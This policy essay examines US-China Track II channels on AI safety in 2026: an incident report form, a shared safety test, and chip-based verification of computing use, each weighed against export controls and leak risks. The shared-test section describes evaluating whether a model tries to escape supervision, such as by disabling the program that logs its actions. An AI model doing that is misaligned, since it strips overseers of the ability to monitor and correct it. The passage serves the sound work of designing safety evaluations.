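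On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had published the digital economy group's agreement.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an interviewer they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives his account. The Chinese account was less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the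 two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit that day, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Nine days later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent didn't mention the incident line in his reported remarks on Shenzhen, and it is unclear whether the line is open. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

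### Signs of unofficial influence

On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre published a short list of areas where she thought the two countries could cooperate, including technical exchanges on testing models for safety, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. By mid-November the governments had agreed to set up an incident line, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing. Xiao works on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and appeared on stage with Edelman in Geneva that summer. IAPS researchers had also published their notification proposal before Bessent made his.

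The order of events is consistent with Track II work having influenced officials, but there is a simpler possible explanation. An official worried about AI accidents could have got the idea of an alert line from the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Better evidence would be a detail that officials were unlikely to invent themselves, like the sealed case of the 1962 black boxes, but the official announcements are too short to contain one. If the incident line eventually uses a severity scale from an earlier Track II draft, the connection will be much easier to show.

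### Choosing safe subjects

In a 2024 IAPS paper, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams listed subjects for Track II groups to discuss without spreading dangerous knowledge or revealing how capable a country's systems were. They included a subject if a useful discussion of it needed neither unpublished technical details nor unpublished facts about capabilities.

Discussions can also leak information indirectly. If an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may infer that its models have acquired it. A full description of how a company audits its models could reveal something about their design or training data. Even a delegation's choice of subject can be informative. If it talks mostly about cyberattacks, listeners may suspect that it has seen something alarming in its own laboratories.

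Safety methods needed a further check because some also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, is the standard example. Guest and Williams preferred work on how AI systems interact, how to stop them from seeking power, and how to detect unusual behaviour.

Their method covers only what is on the agenda. It doesn't deal with spies who target participants at a hotel, and it doesn't weigh a subject's benefits against its risks. They acknowledge that it also has a drawback, since discussions would often be more productive if participants could describe experiments on unreleased systems. The safest subjects therefore tend to be those on which company insiders have the least to add.

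In 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked a similar question about joint research between rivals, which involves more than conversation. They also considered the risk that a partner might use the project to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared code. They concluded that shared protocols and methods for verifying AI agreements may be suitable areas for cooperation. But some verification methods need special hardware, and American export controls are strictest on advanced chips, so joint work on verification could be hard to do lawfully even if it is fairly safe.

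### An incident report form

The incident form is already more than an idea, in the sense that both governments have agreed to warn each other about something. The two engineers can design it almost entirely from public material. For example, China's AI Safety Governance Framework has included a system for grading risks since September 2025, according to the Asia Society. They could match their severity scale to that system so that a Chinese official could fill in the form using familiar categories.

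Export law doesn't stop these channels, which need little money and can do much of their work by video. The difficulty is still the 24-hour deadline, because only company insiders can judge it, and secrecy or travel rules may keep them out of the discussion.

They could avoid the problem by counting the hours from when the developer confirms an incident, or by setting no deadline in hours. The convention on early notification that governments signed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 sets none and requires states to report "forthwith". Either change would weaken the form, since a slow developer could comply, but the form would still reach an official.

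For a prototype, each team could fill in the form for the same public and invented incidents and compare the results. A joint trial would then send practice alerts between two government offices. That trial must wait for the governments. As of 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public information on who would staff the line. Company secrecy and China's data rules would make real cases harder to use than invented ones.

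### A shared test for dangerous behaviour

Guest and Williams consider technical exchanges low-risk when they concern tests of whether a model will try to escape supervision, for instance by switching off the program that records its actions. In one such test, a laboratory in each country could give the same model the same 200 tasks on a simulated computer network and count how often it tries to escape supervision.

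The two scores will rarely match exactly. If the model misbehaves in about 30 per cent of the 200 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 times as large, about 4.6 points. If the tasks are independent, the laboratories' scores should therefore be within about 9 points of each other 95 per cent of the time. A larger gap suggests that the laboratories ran the test differently, perhaps because one of them allowed the model more time. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes tested the same open-weight model together and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

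As with any evaluation code, the laboratories can either publish the tasks, which would let developers train their models to pass, or keep them private, which would make them subject to export controls. They would then need a licence to share the tasks with one of the natural partners, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Washington put on the Entity List in 2025.

The laboratories could avoid this problem by publishing only a specification and a few examples, from which each would write its own secret tasks. Each could also publish a digital fingerprint of its tasks in advance and the tasks themselves afterwards, so that the other could check that none had been swapped. No unpublished code would cross a border. One set of tasks may be harder than the other, so the laboratories would first have to measure the difference on several open-weight models.

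Professors and institute staff can do all this without company engineers. They need months of computing and staff time, and private funding is safer because of the conditions on American grants. The project could therefore complete a joint trial on open-weight models.

The test faces more serious obstacles with the leading American models, which are closed. The Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used the export regulations in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get past its safeguards. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without access to it, which can sound like a demand for American technology to people in Washington. Each country could test its own closed models and exchange only the scores. But a score on a dangerous task reveals something about a model's capability, which is one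 of the two things Guest and Williams wanted to protect.

It is also unclear who in Washington would receive the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced models than any other civilian agency, but it can't block a model's release. Administration officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations for a time, and it has had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers. Bessent's November speech suggests the political side of the government would now accept a proposal about testing, but he would need CAISI's staff, or people with similar expertise, to assess it.

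### A check on computing use

The third proposal would let one country confirm how the other is using its data centres, for example that nobody is secretly training a model above an agreed size. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, published a scheme for this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check that the resulting weights had the same fingerprints. If the developer had trained something else, the fingerprints on its chips wouldn't match the record.

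Inspectors could detect a hidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner hides a run on 1,000 of them. Inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of missing the run with each chip they check, so their chance of missing it after 44 chips is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent. If the owner uses only 500 chips, they need to check about 90 for the same odds. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the stored fingerprints, and these conditions are much harder to meet than checking enough chips.

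Researchers in both countries can discuss and publish such schemes freely. They can share less at the design stage, because a fingerprinting feature inside an advanced chip depends on the manufacturer's confidential designs, which are controlled technology. A device outside the chip that measures power use or traffic between machines reveals less about the chip and could follow an open specification. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the options in 2025 and thought such devices could eventually form part of a reliable system, but warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

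Building a prototype together would be difficult. An American who brought a monitor attached to advanced chips to Beijing would be exporting the chips. Using Chinese chips instead may not help, because the Commerce Department warned in guidance in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Two teams could still build devices separately from the same published plan, each with its own country's parts. To guard against hidden functions, each team could make many copies and let the other choose some at random to take apart. American and Chinese engineers would still have to meet for that, and the best qualified Chinese engineers probably work for companies whose staff need permission to travel.

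A joint trial would need a working data centre, its owner's consent and permission from both governments. Using a site in a third country would avoid some of these requirements, but the November rule on remote access limits how much computing power the site's owner could give a Chinese company without a licence. A trial below that limit could show that the device worked, but might not show whether it could handle training runs as large as those that worry governments.

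Officials also have no immediate use for the result, because the two countries have not agreed on any limit on computing that would need checking. Both countries have reasons to distrust the hardware. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, lists among the measures in the Senate's defence bill a Chip Security Act, which would require businesses to track their chips to stop smuggling. In July 2025, when members of Congress were already calling for such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. A Chinese official could easily take a verification device for a back door.

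| Stage | Incident form | Shared test | Computing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Both governments have agreed to an incident line | Open, and officials expect to discuss testing | Open |
| Design | Narrowed by company secrecy and travel rules | Narrowed by export controls to published or separately written tasks | Narrowed by export controls to devices outside the chip |
| Prototype | Open for public and invented incidents | Open for open-weight models, though grant conditions may delay it | Joint building blocked without a licence |
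| Joint trial | Delayed until each government names an office | Open for open-weight models, mostly blocked for closed ones | Blocked unless both governments make exceptions |

### The case that the restrictions disqualify the channels

A critic could argue that the channels cannot carry technical proposals, because otherwise at least one should have reached officials by now with a measurement or a procedure attached. After seven years of dialogue, the two governments have a sentence on nuclear weapons, an incident line with no public procedures, and an unexplained understanding about military AI, none of which required an engineer.

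The restrictions also compound. A joint project may need an export licence, a visa, exit permission, a funder and a company's consent. If the chance of getting each is 70 per cent and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all five is about 17 per cent. In practice the decisions are linked, because a friendly summit improves the odds of all five and a spying scandal lowers them, but an organiser planning a year ahead can't know which to expect. Replacing people who can't take part may allow a meeting to go ahead, but without the knowledge that made it worth holding.

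Politics could quickly make matters worse. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November after reports of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Leaders of both parties in the House then backed tighter limits on chip exports, and a Bloomberg columnist quoted by MacCarthy thought the affair had ended the remaining hope of cooperation on AI safety. The official channel is also fragile. The Asia Society points out that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington, and argues that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel, not a process" if there are no agencies able to do the technical work.

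This case is convincing for the computing check and for tests of closed models, but weaker as a general claim because the poor results have other possible causes. Official talks on AI stopped for two years after Geneva, so even an excellent proposal had no official negotiation to enter. The critic must also assume that proposals leave traces, but governments tolerate Track II partly because it is deniable.

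### The case that the channels still work

The rules mostly restrict unpublished technology, and two of the three proposals need little of it. Engineers can publish a form, a test specification and the results on open-weight models without a licence. Their governments have now said they want to talk about incidents and testing; they had not said so in early 2026.

Tighter controls have not stopped the AI talks. Bessent proposed the incident line while chip controls were not open to negotiation, and the new limits on remote access took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. A week before the meeting, MacCarthy predicted that the AI dialogue would continue despite the Nvidia scandal, and the presidents did discuss AI.

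The technical communities have also moved closer together. MacCarthy describes a new report that discusses AI risks in vocabulary familiar to Western researchers. It comes from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international body affiliated with China's internet regulator. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the most serious risks. Engineers who want to compare severity scales can now start from documents like these, which mostly did not exist in 2019.

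Cold War channels worked under rules that were stricter in several respects, yet in 1986 both governments let a private group install seismometers near a nuclear test site. The comparison with AI is weakest on who can approve such exceptions. In 1986 the people who could approve them worked for the two governments, or for an academy that one of them controlled. An exception for AI may also need approval from companies such as Anthropic or Alibaba, and neither government has shown that it would seek that approval for a Track II group.

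### Leaks and concessions

Some opponents would object to these channels even if they worked perfectly. They argue that China learns more from the conversations than the United States does, because American companies have the more advanced models. A careful agenda reduces this risk but can't remove it, since people say more over dinner than they planned to, and the guest list alone may be useful to a spy.

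Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' reply that discussions of AI safety also give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer for the United States if the Chinese participants know something it doesn't. But in giving it, the officials concede their opponents' point that such meetings reveal capabilities, and a Chinese security official could use the same argument to keep Chinese engineers at home.

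Whether revealing capabilities is harmful depends on what the other side believed beforehand. A government that overestimates its rival may relax when it learns the truth, while one that finds it is only slightly behind may race harder. Guest and Williams found that formal models of such races gave conflicting results. They thought the ordinary security worry, that a rival can attack a weakness it knows about, was better founded.

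The other objection is that Beijing demands concessions from Washington just for agreeing to meet. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain about this, and that readers who share the complaint may reject Track II talks however safe the agenda is. Events in 2026 give the complaint limited support. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. If Beijing wanted looser controls in return for talking about AI safety, it had not got them by then.

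A concession could still be hard to see, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, where officials can exchange a delay on one issue for a purchase of coal on another. Chinese experts have the opposite worry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views the same newsletter summarises, supports exchanges on incident reporting and testing, but says China would not accept a passive place in frameworks that the United States alone had defined. A Track II group can address her objection by having both sides write the specification from the start. It cannot influence what trade negotiators offer each other, but it can keep its own work separate by refusing to make a meeting conditional on chips or tariffs.
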